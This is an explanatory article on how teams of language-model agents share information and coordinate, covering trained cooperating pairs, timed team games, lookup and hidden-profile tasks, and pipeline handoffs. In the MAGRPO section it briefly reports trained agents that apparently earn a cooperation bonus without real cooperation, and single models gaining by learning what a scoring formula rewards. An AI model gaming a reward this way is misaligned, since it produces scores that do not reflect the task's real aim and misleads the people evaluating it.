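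The introductions improved mostly in structure and consistency. In the pipeline, the second writer has read the first part and can reuse its vocabulary, which raises consistency from 64% to 98%. Consistency reaches only 72% in discussion, where both agents can borrow words at the same time, so one may adopt words that its partner is about to drop.

The same formula gives the single model a lower return on introductions than any team. The single model loses most of its points on structure, where the teams benefit from writing two parts of similar length, so a human reader might rank the introductions differently.

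### Training two agents to work together

Agents can fit their work together without messages if they share a convention, and joint training can give them one. Liu and colleagues developed a reinforcement learning method called MAGRPO (Multi-Agent Group Relative Policy Optimization). In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

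In the coding task, both agents receive the same prompts as in naive concatenation. The helper writes G versions of `aux`, and the main agent writes G versions of the main function. The software pairs the first with the first, the second with the second, and so on, which gives G programs with returns R₁ to R_G. The *group-relative advantage* of program g is its return minus the group's average:

A_g = R_g − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

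Suppose four programs earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so their advantages are 0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. Training then adjusts each agent i to increase

J_i = (1/G) Σ A_g log π_i(a_ig | h_i)

where a_ig is the function that agent i contributed to program g, h_i is the text in its context, and π_i is the probability it gives to writing that function. Both agents become more likely to write what they wrote for the 0.9 program and less likely to write what they wrote for the 0.2 program.

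Each program gets a single advantage as a whole, so a good `aux` counts against the helper when it is paired with a bad main function. The method relies on many samples to even this out. Because Liu and colleagues compare programs within a group, they don't have to train another model to estimate how good an average answer would be.

They give both agents the same reward because separate rewards can lead agents to make choices that lower the team's total. In their example, a team earns 10 if both agents choose option 1, 7 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. With a shared reward, option 1 is better for each agent whatever the other does. But suppose the reward is split so that each agent gets 5 when both choose option 1, and when only one does, that agent gets 1 and the other gets 6. If one agent chooses option 1, the other then earns more by choosing option 2, so the team can end up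 with 7 instead of 10.

After training, the coding pair passed 71.2% of the CoopHumanEval tests, up from 40.1%, working in a single turn without messages. The fine-tuned 7B model passed 66.7%. On HumanEval, the trained pair reached 61.6%, slightly below the single model's 64.8%. The pair responded in 1.5 seconds, faster than the untrained pipeline. On the writing tasks, the trained pair's returns rose to 94.5% for summaries and 93.1% for introductions, still in 2.1 seconds.

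Liu and colleagues describe several ways in which the trained agents divided the work. In one problem, the main function must return one value for prime numbers and another for the rest, and `aux` tests whether the number is prime. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in solutions to `prime_fib`, where the agents could otherwise disagree about whether `aux` tests for primes or lists Fibonacci numbers. In another problem, the main function goes through a string and calls `aux` to switch the case of each letter.

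These divisions fail if `aux` is wrong. More often, the main agent took a safer role by writing a backup for `aux` or adding small steps around it, such as a check for empty input. A main agent that can solve the whole problem doesn't need to know what its partner wrote. The cooperation bonus may encourage this, since a main function that calls `aux` and contains a full backup can earn it even if the helper contributes nothing. Some of the improvement probably comes from main agents depending less on the helper.

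A second version of MAGRPO, which gives the agents two turns, passed 75.0% of the tests on CoopHumanEval and 68.4% on HumanEval. But between the turns, tools check the program for errors, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, whose prompt includes both functions and example unit tests, can suggest edits to each agent. The pair therefore gets information that neither agent has in the other structures. When Liu and colleagues let the agents revise without outside feedback, the second turn scored about the same as the first.

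The trained pair beat the untrained pipeline, but this doesn't show that agents work better without communicating, because Liu and colleagues did not train a pipeline or a discussing pair. They note that both could be trained, though they expect the training to be less stable.

### Other tasks and longer ones

The same Northeastern University laboratory repeated the comparison in two later papers. In *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the main coding agent a newer 4B model and kept a 3B helper. They also added two Minecraft tasks. In one, two agents with different materials build a word out of blocks, and in the other, they build a house while spiders attack. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) added travel planning and function calling, in which agents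 turn a request into commands for other software.

No model in the table had extra training for the task. The Minecraft scores measure how much the agents' building overlaps with the target building, as the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover together.

| Task | Concatenation | Pipeline | Discussion | Larger single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, score (%) | 22.7 | 21.7 | 22.3 | 30.3 |
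| Introductions, score (%) | 49.0 | 57.0 | 54.3 | 44.0 |
| CoopHumanEval, pass rate (%) | 50.0 | 62.5 | 25.0 | 56.3 |
| Minecraft word, overlap (%) | 5.9 | 18.7 | 6.5 | 36.6 |
| Minecraft house, overlap (%) | 46.1 | 41.3 | 38.1 | 43.2 |
| Function calling, correct (%) | 12.8 | 25.5 | 9.8 | 47.5 |
| Travel plans without basic errors (%) | 66.2 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 71.3 |

The pipeline leads the other two structures on five of the seven tasks, though its lead on travel plans is less than a point. Discussion never comes first. The single model beats all three teams on four tasks, even though it answers only once. The coding environment allows two turns and the Minecraft environment allows four.

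Function calling shows why concatenation can do so badly. If a request needs the same function called for two cities, each agent should take one city, but agents that can't see each other's calls may both choose the same one. In the pipeline, the second agent can add the missing call, and the share of correct answers doubles.

On the Minecraft house-building task, concatenation had the highest overlap of the three structures, but its players finished with the least health, 21.8% compared with 30.6% in the pipeline. The agents had to divide their effort between building and fighting, so a better house doesn't necessarily mean better teamwork.

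In coding, discussion cut the pass rate from 50% to 25%. Missed adaptations alone can't explain this drop, because simultaneous revision never did worse than no revision in the earlier example with two interfaces. Agents in that example kept their choices if they already matched. Real agents rewrite their functions even when their choices match, so they can break a program that already worked. The sample is again small, since 50%, 62.5% and 25% correspond to 8, 10 and 4 problems out of 16.

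The actor-critic paper mainly concerns training for tasks with several turns, where MAGRPO becomes expensive. At each turn the software samples K joint answers, and each of these leads to a different next turn that needs K more. For n agents and H turns, the number of model calls per episode is

N = nK(K^H − 1) / (K − 1)

With four samples (K = 4), two agents need 40 calls for two turns and 680 for four. For the Minecraft tasks, Liu and colleagues reduced K to 2, which lowers the four-turn total to 60 but makes the estimates noisier.

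An *actor-critic* method avoids this tree. The agents are the actors, and a *critic* is another model that learns to predict the remaining reward from what has happened so far. If V is the critic's prediction, r the reward for the current turn and γ a discount on later rewards, the advantage of that turn is

δ = r + γV(next turn) − V(this turn)

A positive δ means the turn went better than the critic predicted, so training can start to credit the turn before the episode ends. The paper compares one central critic, which reads both agents' histories, with separate critics that each read one. Both types are used only during training, and the trained agents still work without messages.

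On CoopHumanEval, the pair trained with a central critic reached 75.2%, about the same as MAGRPO's 74.3%, but its results became stable after about 2,000 steps, compared with about 5,000 for MAGRPO. On the Minecraft word task, it reached 68.5% and MAGRPO reached 50.6%. Pairs trained with separate critics did worse, reaching 59.1% on CoopHumanEval and 44.6% on the Minecraft task. Each separate critic has to predict the team's reward without seeing the partner, whose behavior keeps changing as it learns.

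This paper also reports results for single models on the earlier writing tasks, summaries and introductions. Trained on the same formula as the pairs, they scored between 91.0% and 95.3%, as high as the pairs did. Much of MAGRPO's gain on these tasks must therefore come from learning what the formula rewards. The pair's advantage was that it took about 2 seconds instead of 4.

Liu and colleagues' preference-learning paper trains agents on judgments about which of two solutions is better, and compares training with and without shared context. In the centralized version, one policy reads everything both agents would see and produces the joint solution, so it resembles a single agent more than two agents exchanging messages. Shared information still helped under joint training. With one training method, the centralized version raised correct function calls from 22.7% to 38.5%, the coding pass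 rate from 61.0% to 64.4%, and travel plans without basic errors from 70.5% to 76.4%.

They also tried training silent pairs on comparisons with solutions from the centralized version, but the coding pass rate fell to 20.3%, far below the untrained pair's. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference in information. A centralized solution can match `aux` to the main function in ways that two agents can't reproduce without seeing each other's work.

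### Training agents that exchange messages

Chen and colleagues, from the same laboratory, trained pairs of agents that do message each other, on tasks where each agent lacks something its partner has. In one of their six tasks, an explorer can only read a file system and an editor can only change it, so the editor can move or delete a file only if it learned the file's location in an earlier turn. In another task, two agents build a bridge from opposite sides of a gap, and each sees only the area around itself.

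Their method adds a *belief* to each agent. A small network reads a structured record of what the agent has seen and been told, such as which files it knows about, and updates a compact summary after every turn. The agent uses this summary along with the text in its context. During training, the network must also predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's next type of action. The software can grade these predictions after the episode, when the true answers are available. At run time, each agent keeps only its own summary, built from information it has.

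All agents use a 4B model. The table shows four of the six tasks.

| Method | Gathering resources (%) | Building a bridge (%) | Using a simulated phone (%) | Editing files (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair, parallel | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.0 | 25.3 |
| Untrained pair, pipeline | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 4.6 |
| Trained single agent | 70.1 | 30.1 | 55.8 | 66.9 |
| Trained pair, no beliefs | 78.4 | 80.6 | 59.2 | 58.9 |
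| Trained pair with beliefs | 92.8 | 94.4 | 77.5 | 73.0 |

The untrained pipeline did no better than parallel work on any of these four tasks, and it did much worse at editing files. In the file task, the editor gains little by acting after the explorer, because it can't move or delete a file whose location it learned during the current turn. This explains why the pipeline doesn't help, but not why it does so much worse than parallel work, which Chen and colleagues don't examine. Parallel work here is not quite naive concatenation, because agents that act at the same time can read each other's messages on the next turn.

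File editing was also the only task in the table where a trained single agent beat the trained pair without beliefs. The single agent can both read and write, so it never has to pass a location to a partner. With beliefs, the pair beat the single agent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to better tracking of when the editor is ready to act.

Predicting the partner's actions helped most on the bridge task, while predicting hidden facts helped more in the other tasks. Versions with only one kind of prediction scored between the pair without beliefs and the full method. The evaluation sets are small, with 13 file tasks and three bridge maps. The agents were also rewarded for useful messages and other intermediate steps, so they didn't have to learn from final success alone that communicating was worthwhile.

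### When messages cost playing time

The teams in the Northeastern experiments used models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and the experiments measured response time but did not count it against the agents. *COOP²* used larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and gave each team a fixed amount of real time.

In its main environment, MA-Crafter, agents explore a grid, collect materials and make tools. Wood is worth 1 point, stone 10, coal and iron 25 each, and diamond 80. The valuable materials require better tools and more agents. Two agents must collect coal at the same moment, and three must collect iron or diamond. The environment pauses until every agent has a plan, so a team that talks longer gets fewer steps.

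*COOP²* compares teams without messages, teams with a leader, and teams whose agents speak in a fixed order before acting. The paper calls this last structure a chain. Unlike agents in a pipeline, agents in a chain pass on plans instead of finished work, and then all act together. The table gives average scores over five runs.

| Model and team size | No messages | Leader | Ordered discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
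| GPT-5.4-mini, 3 agents | 146.8 | 39.4 | 29.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout, 3 agents | 30.4 | 24.0 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4, 3 agents | 809.0 | 266.8 | 181.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 6 agents | 86.8 | 141.8 | 27.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout, 6 agents | 32.6 | 50.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5.4, 6 agents | 691.4 | 230.4 | 34.6 |

Teams without messages scored highest in four of the six cases. A leader helped the two weaker models in teams of six, and ordered discussion scored lowest every time. Some averages are very uncertain. For example, the team of three GPT-5.4-mini agents that exchanged no messages averaged 146.8 with a standard deviation of 141.6, so a few good runs may account for most of its lead.

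The lost time explains part of the result. Three GPT-5.4 agents completed about 100 steps without messages, 68 with a leader and 54 with ordered discussion. Six agents completed only 21 steps with ordered discussion. For Llama-4-Scout, lost time seems to explain the entire drop in score, because its teams scored more points per step with ordered discussion than without messages (0.63 against 0.48 for three agents).

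For GPT-5.4, points per step also fell, from 8.2 without messages to 3.4 with ordered discussion in teams of three. The clock may still explain this drop, since agents must make tools before they can get the valuable materials, and a team that runs out of time early misses the most productive steps. *COOP²* also found that later speakers tended to follow earlier ones and were slower to move on to new materials. Stopping the clock during discussion would separate these causes, but the paper doesn't include such a run.

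Messages did make GPT-5.4's plans more feasible. The paper measures how far the agents fell short of the required tools or other prerequisites when they tried to collect something. For teams of three, this shortfall dropped from 0.24 without messages to 0.11 with a leader and 0.07 with ordered discussion. With GPT-5.4-mini, it rose from 0.23 to 0.57 under a leader, because the leader assigned tasks the others didn't yet have the tools for and they attempted them anyway.

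*COOP²* therefore also tests a method that opens a conversation only when one is likely to be needed. Before the agents act, the software checks whether their plans for each task meet the task's requirements. If they don't, it connects the agents working on that task and sends them the unmet requirements. In one run that used GPT-5.4-mini and had a leader, the agents kept planning to collect wood after they had enough to make tools. The software opened a conversation, and they switched to making tools, then collected stone and later coal.

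## When does asking first beat sending everything once?

Asking first helps when one agent holds many facts, only a few of them matter, and only its partner knows which. The partner can send a short question and get a short answer, while a single message sent without a question has to cover everything the partner might ask. The advantage disappears when all the facts fit into one short message, or when the agents fail to ask. Asking also helps little when the agents don't know what they are missing. Groups in that position do far better if every agent sends all its facts at the start.

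### The INDEX problem

Suppose one agent holds a repair manual that lists, for each of K error codes, whether the machine needs service. Another agent sees which code the machine shows and has to decide whether to call a technician. Computer scientists call this the *INDEX problem*, in which one side has a string of K bits, the other has a position in the string, and they need the bit at that position.

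INDEX comes from communication complexity, which studies how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something that depends on what each privately holds. Yao (1979), in *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing*, considered two people who take turns sending single bits, and looked for the fewest bits they need.

If the agent with the manual sends one message without knowing the code, it needs K bits to guarantee a correct answer. With fewer than K bits, there are fewer possible messages than the 2ᴷ possible manuals, so two manuals must lead to the same message. Those manuals differ in at least one row. If the machine shows that row's code, the reader gives the same answer for both manuals and is wrong for one of them.

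Kremer, Nisan and Ron (1999) proved in *On Randomized One-Round Communication Complexity* that the message must still grow in proportion to K even if some mistakes are allowed. Their proof implies that when K is at least 15 and all manuals and codes are equally likely, a message of K/15 bits or fewer leads to a wrong answer more than an eighth of the time.

If the agent that sees the code speaks first, it needs log₂ K bits (rounded up) to name the row, and the reply takes one more. For K = 64, the exchange takes 7 bits, compared with 64 for sending the whole manual. Doubling the number of rows doubles the one-way message but adds only one bit to the question.

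One-way exchange can also require little communication if the agent that sees the code sends it to the agent with the manual, which can then look up the answer. A reply is necessary only if the agent that sees the code also has to act on the answer.

### When a probability is enough

These counts assume that both sides encode their messages perfectly and follow the protocol. Chu and Shen tested how well language models do this, and distinguish three requirements for a successful exchange. *Sufficiency* means the message format can carry the information the decision depends on. *Selection* means the sender picks out the relevant facts, and *utilization* means the reader uses them correctly.

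They generated artificial cases for which they could calculate the correct answer or probability exactly. Most of the agents ran on Alibaba's Qwen3.5, in versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters. They limited how many tokens agents could deliver to one another, and set a separate, larger limit on the tokens agents used for reasoning. When an agent chose to send a fact, software copied it word for word, so the agent couldn't garble it.

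In the monitoring task, three agents estimate the probability that a machine is faulty, starting from 50%. Each agent reads a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all of them see the result of a shared inspection. Suppose the inspection is right 75% of the time and indicates a fault. This raises the odds of a fault to 3 to 1. A sensor that also indicates a fault multiplies the odds by 7/3. If all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent combines its own reading with the inspection and reports odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%.

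The average of the reports is 87.5%, which ignores the fact that three separate sensors agree. Multiplying the odds gives 343 to 1, which counts the inspection three times. The correct rule divides out the extra counts:

joint odds = O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ / O_Sⁿ⁻¹

Here O₁ to Oₙ are the agents' odds and O_S is the odds from the shared information alone. In the example this gives odds of 343/9, or about 38 to 1, which is a probability of 97.4%. With this rule, the Qwen agents' reports gave the exact answer for all 32 combinations of readings. The rule works because the sensors err independently.

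Combining the agents' probabilities fails when the facts matter only together, as with the two connector types. Chu and Shen made that task harder by adding capacity and temperature requirements. The combined estimate was right in 44 of 60 cases, while a reader that received the order and product details, forwarded by a fixed rule, was right in all 60. By a simple count, 46 of the 64 possible order-product pairs are incompatible, so always answering "incompatible" would do about as well as the combined estimate.

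The Qwen agents had reported their own probabilities exactly, so the 16 errors come from the format. Chu and Shen also show how to calculate such a loss in advance. Let Y be the outcome, S the shared information, U all the private evidence and P the agents' exact probabilities. The loss is

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)

where H measures how uncertain the outcome remains. For the two connector types, Δ is log 2, or about 0.693, which means that the reports remove none of the uncertainty.

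In nine versions of another task, each agent had a sensor reading and half of a two-part code, and the halves were informative only together. For the larger Qwen model, the measured penalty for sending probabilities instead of facts stayed within 0.020 of Δ. The smaller model's penalty deviated more from Δ because the model misjudged probabilities and sometimes gave invalid answers even when it had all the facts.

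### Picking the right rows

Chu and Shen's lookup task is the INDEX problem with manuals of 16 or 64 rows. With a limit of 64 delivered tokens, asking first solved all 100 cases with either Qwen model. A fixed rule that sent as many rows as would fit, without knowing the code, solved 74. When everyone could see the code from the start, both methods solved all 100, so the gap comes from the sender not knowing the code.

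The fixed rule's message had room for seven rows, and these included the right one in 29 of the 100 cases. In the other 71, the reader had to guess between two answers. Agents that chose the rows themselves did worse, with 66 and 69 correct answers, because they sent fewer rows than would fit. The smaller model sent 2.8 rows on average and the larger one sent 4.9.

Much of the advantage of asking first came from the message format, which spelled out each row in the form "E017=1". A full 64-row manual took 460 tokens this way. If both sides agree on the order of the rows, the sender can leave out the row codes and write the answers as hexadecimal digits, each covering four rows. The same manual then takes about 30 tokens, including the separately sent code, and asking first loses its advantage.

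The table compares the two methods for the larger Qwen model, with 25 manuals of each size. The first two number columns give the theoretical minimum in bits.

| Rows in manual | Bits, one message | Bits, asking first | Correct, compact message, 64 tokens | Correct, compact message, 256 tokens | Correct, asking first, 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 5 | 25 | – | 25 |
| 64 | 64 | 7 | 25 | – | 25 |
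| 256 | 256 | 9 | 22 | 25 | 25 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 25 |

Taking turns can also hurt selection if it splits the budget badly. In the compatibility task, the larger model gave 60 correct answers out of 60 when agents selected facts independently, but only 53 when they took turns. The first speaker had room for its three relevant facts, which took up 19 of its 21 tokens, but its instructions included advice to send at most two. The order's temperature requirement was missing from 40 of the 60 exchanges.

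### When the reader has everything and still gets it wrong

At 1,024 rows and 256 tokens, the reader received the complete manual every time but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It had to find one digit in a string of 256 and decode it. When Chu and Shen raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens without changing the prompt, it got all 25 right. In this case, asking first reduced the reader's work as well as the length of the message.

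But asking first works only if the agent sends a question. Google's Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model, left out the question in 32 of 50 lookups, almost always by sending an empty message. It got 35 answers right, compared with 37 when the fixed rule sent rows. In the 16 cases where both the question and the right row reached the reader, every answer was correct.

The smaller Qwen model omitted the question less often, but its reader seldom expressed uncertainty when the code was missing. The model made 18 errors across all the lookups in which agents wrote in turn. In all 18, the code never reached the reader, yet in 17 the reader gave one answer a probability of 100%. Software that checks for a missing question before the reader answers would catch this kind of failure.

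Asking first also used more computation, even when it shortened the messages. It takes three model calls (the question, the reply and the final answer), while the fixed rule takes only the last. In the 64-token lookups, asking first cut the larger model's delivered tokens from 61 to 28 but raised its total token use from 4,680 to 12,203. For the 1,024-row manual, it used about eight times as many tokens as the compact message. A designer who mainly wants to limit computation may therefore prefer to send the whole manual and accept a few errors.

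### Exchanging actions or probabilities

Sometimes an agent can't send its facts because they are too long or its partner can't interpret them. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) examines what a short message should contain instead. It compares agents that share only their preferred action with agents that share a probability for each action.

In their three-bit example, Alice sees b₁ and b₃ and Bob sees b₂. Each bit is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct action is either 1 or 0, and the probability that it is 1 is

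p = 0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃

Suppose b₁ = +1. Alice doesn't know b₂, so the last two terms average out to zero and her estimate is 0.70. She tells Bob that she prefers action 1, so he can infer that b₁ = +1. His estimate is then 0.85 if b₂ = +1 and 0.55 if b₂ = −1. He prefers action 1 in both cases, so Alice learns nothing about b₂ from his reply. Without b₂ she can't use b₃, so she repeats action 1, and neither agent learns anything from further rounds.

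If they exchange probabilities, Bob replies with 0.85 or 0.55. Alice can work out b₂ from this number and add the last term.

| b₂ | b₃ | Alice's first estimate | Bob's estimate | Alice's final estimate | Better action | Choice if they exchange only actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
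| −1 | −1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |

The case b₁ = −1 is symmetric, so agents that exchange only actions choose the worse action a quarter of the time. With these weights, the worse action is still correct 45% of the time, compared with 55% for the better one, so the average success rate falls by only 2.5 percentage points.

Shi and colleagues prove a more general version for longer chains of bits. Each time the agents exchange probabilities, they add one more bit to what they jointly know. This requires different evidence to lead to different probabilities. Bob, for example, reports 0.55 only when b₂ = −1. The connector example violates this condition because an agent there reports 50% whatever it sees.

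The probabilities also have to be *calibrated*, meaning that the actions an agent gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. Suppose Bob defers too much to Alice and moves only half as far from her probability as he should. When she reports 0.70, he reports 0.625 instead of 0.55, or 0.775 instead of 0.85. Alice can still tell the two reports apart, but if she treats 0.625 as calibrated and adds her own evidence, she ends up at 0.525 instead of 0.45 and picks the wrong action.

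Correcting Bob's report can fix this without changing Bob. Shi and colleagues collect past conversations in which the correct action is known, and train a small network to predict that action from an agent's report and the message before it. The network can learn that a report of 0.625 after a message of 0.70 should be corrected to 0.55. Its output then replaces the agent's report.

The test used mazes of 6 by 6 cells, in a task adapted from an earlier benchmark. Each agent sees a different half of the cells, and the two must agree on every move. One wrong move ends the game.

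Shi and colleagues trained small models to solve mazes over four rounds. The models solved more mazes with each round when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged actions. Each round used a new model trained from scratch, so the improvement must have come through the messages. When the researchers distorted the probabilities to be overconfident and too close to the partner's last report, success fell from round to round. Correcting the distortion restored nearly all of the lost success.

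Shi and colleagues ran four general-purpose OpenAI models on 30 mazes, ten times each. Stating probabilities worked about as well as naming an action, or worse, with GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly better with GPT-4.1-mini. Correcting the probabilities at least doubled the number of mazes each model solved in the fourth round.

Part of that gain comes from the goal's fixed position and has little to do with pooling evidence. The goal is always at the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues also tried a crude rule that replaces any report favoring up or left with equal probabilities for down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rule did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the rule after several rounds, which suggests that it also made the probabilities more informative.

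Longer messages did worst. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano passed on their full responses, they solved almost no mazes, though GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% when it sees the whole maze. An agent's private information is only 18 cells, which would fit in a very short message. Chu and Shen had software copy the facts to the partner, but Shi and colleagues didn't do this with the cells. Their result therefore shows that free-form messages failed, but not that sending the cells directly would fail.

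### Agents that may provide, seek, both or neither

In tasks like INDEX, it is obvious which agent should ask, but in the task from *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), either agent may need something from the other. Two agents sit on opposite sides of a table and must place objects in four bins. Each agent knows only some of the rules about how the objects relate, for example that two of them belong in the same row. Each agent can also reach only two of the bins, so it may have to pass objects across the table.

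An agent spends its turn either moving an object or communicating. Peng and colleagues compare four versions of the game, in which agents may volunteer rules, ask about an object, do both, or do neither. Agents that may only ask can still answer their partner's questions. They trained small open models on example games for each version and tested them on 300 new games. The table gives the percentage of games solved. The agents in the first three columns wrote out their reasoning before acting.

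| Agents may | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B, no written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide and seek | 58.7 | 29.7 | 44.7 | 27.3 |
| Seek only | 56.7 | 52.3 | 39.3 | 33.7 |
| Provide only | 37.0 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 26.0 |
| Neither | 38.3 | 33.3 | 39.7 | 84.7 |

Asking for rules did better than volunteering them in every column of the table. An agent that volunteers a rule has to guess what its partner still needs, and often guesses wrong. With Llama 3.1, 79% of messages were redundant when agents could only volunteer rules, compared with under 1% when agents shared rules only if asked.

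Silent agents scored 84.7% in the last column, in a game that lets agents try another bin if the first is wrong. Peng and colleagues attribute the score to repeated attempts and memorized patterns of moves, so it is weak evidence against communicating. Qwen did not match that score without written reasoning. The result would probably not carry over to tasks that penalize wrong guesses, such as the mazes.

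Peng and colleagues also added a checker, software that rejects a proposed action if it breaks the game's rules, repeats known information or contradicts what the agent can infer. With the checker, Llama 3.1 agents that wrote out their reasoning solved 89.3% of games when they could both seek and provide information, 82.7% when they could only seek it, 65.3% when they could only provide it and 54.3% when they could do neither.

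Partners with different abilities did worse. When one agent could only provide information and the other could only seek it, the pair solved 41.0% of games even with the checker. The seeker may share a rule only when asked, and the provider can't ask, so the seeker's rules never reach its partner.

Thirty people also played with the agents. They solved 92% of games with a partner that could do both and 91% with a silent one, in about the same number of steps. But the silent agents made more rejected placements (3.6 per game against 1.9), and the players found them more confusing.

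### Facts that nobody knows to ask for

An agent with an error code knows what to look up, but the members of a group given a *hidden profile*, a task from social psychology, don't know that anything is missing. They all have the same shared facts, which favor a wrong option. Each member also has private facts, and combining everyone's private facts reveals the right option. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which *Consilience* (2026) summarizes, found that human groups spend much more time on shared facts than on those only one member has, and that they choose correctly less often than groups in which everyone has all the facts.

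*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turns this kind of task into HiddenBench, a set of 65 problems for language-model agents. In one problem, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies and that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide blocks its walking trails, though there is also a driveway.

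One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. No single fact rules out a destination, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill.

Li and colleagues don't tell the agents that their information differs. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Human groups had the same difficulty on the three problems the researchers wrote by hand. Their accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

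More discussion didn't fix this. On those three problems, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 23.3% of the time after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20, though both figures are uncertain because there were so few problems. Telling the agents that each of them might know something different raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

Li and colleagues tested whether agents fail to share facts or fail to use them by having software add each agent's full information to its first message. In a separate test, an extra agent acted as a secretary and, after each round, summarized what the others had disclosed. They also tried a structured discussion. In each of two rounds, every agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the evidence and voted. The table gives accuracy on 18 of the problems.

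| Method | GPT-4.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Discussion with a secretary | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Structured discussion | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Every agent's facts in its first message | 92.6 | 98.2 |

Once all the facts had been shared, the agents almost always chose correctly, so their main problem was not sharing them. A secretary can summarize only the facts that someone has mentioned. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark, so these 18 problems seem unusually hard for ordinary discussion, and the gains may be smaller across the full benchmark.

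Sending everything once is therefore better here because each agent has only a few facts, and a short message can hold them all. A compact message was enough for small manuals for the same reason. An agent would ask about the dam, for example, only if it suspected that a partner knew something about it. Li and colleagues found that the better models sometimes asked for missing facts, while weaker ones quickly agreed on the option that looked best from the shared facts.

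When agents know what kind of information their partner has, they can do nearly as well through ordinary conversation as a single agent with all the information. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two agents plan a menu based on the ingredients in stock and their guests' preferences. Each agent had part of the information, given as numbers, and a prompt had it estimate the whole situation from the conversation so far. This setup probably made missing information easier to notice. Two GPT-5.1 agents achieved 95.6% of the best possible score, compared with 96.7% for a single GPT-5.1 agent with all the information.

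The same pair did much worse when some of the information came as incomplete descriptions in words, earning 56.0% while the single agent earned 90.7%. Pairs of weaker models did poorly even when the information came as numbers. Two GPT-4.1-mini agents earned 12.1%, while a single one earned 94.6%.

In a few cases the group did better than the single agent. Wang and colleagues also had three agents divide up tasks under limits on shared and private resources, and any plan that broke a limit scored zero. GPT-4.1-mini scored 49.7% as a group and 40.5% alone, and its groups produced valid plans more often (65% against 57%). Wang and colleagues suggest that talking gave the agents a chance to notice and correct mistakes, while the single agent had one attempt and nobody to question it.

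## What is lost and gained as work passes down a pipeline?

An agent that reads only a handoff can't recover source facts the handoff left out, but it can correct some mistakes and add its own reasoning. Designers once needed pipelines to read texts longer than a model's context. Models can now read far more at once, and on short questions a single agent usually does at least as well as a pipeline with the same token limit. In one comparison, handing off short structured records led to better answers than handing off full histories, and used fewer tokens.

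### What a later agent can't restore

Suppose one of four machines has failed, each was equally likely to fail, and a report names the failed one. The first agent reads the report but tells the second only that the machine is in the east hall, which holds two of the four. The second agent, however capable it is, can name the right machine at most half the time. A third agent that reads only the second's output can do no better.

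The general rule is the *data-processing inequality*. Let Y be the correct answer, C the source, and M a handoff written from C. The *mutual information* I(Y; C) is the amount by which reading C reduces uncertainty about Y, or H(Y) − H(Y | C). If M depends on Y only through C, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

In the example, the report provides two bits about the machine and the handoff provides one. The proof adds up the information that C and M jointly give about Y in two different orders:

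I(Y; C) + I(Y; M | C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M)

The second term on the left is zero, because M adds no information about Y for a reader who already has C. The last term can't be negative, so I(Y; C) is at least as large as I(Y; M). In Blackwell's terms, the handoff is a garbling of the source.

The inequality doesn't limit a later agent that can also read the source or look up the missing fact with a tool. It also doesn't account for computation. An arithmetic problem determines its answer, so a worked solution adds no information in this sense, but an agent that receives the solution may do much better than one that receives only the problem.

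In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of models in which a smaller model summarizes a long document and a larger model answers from the summary. Of the summarizer's errors, 36% were wrong answers, 33% were summaries with no answer, and 30% were summaries lacking necessary details. In almost two thirds of these cases, the summary omitted something the larger model needed.

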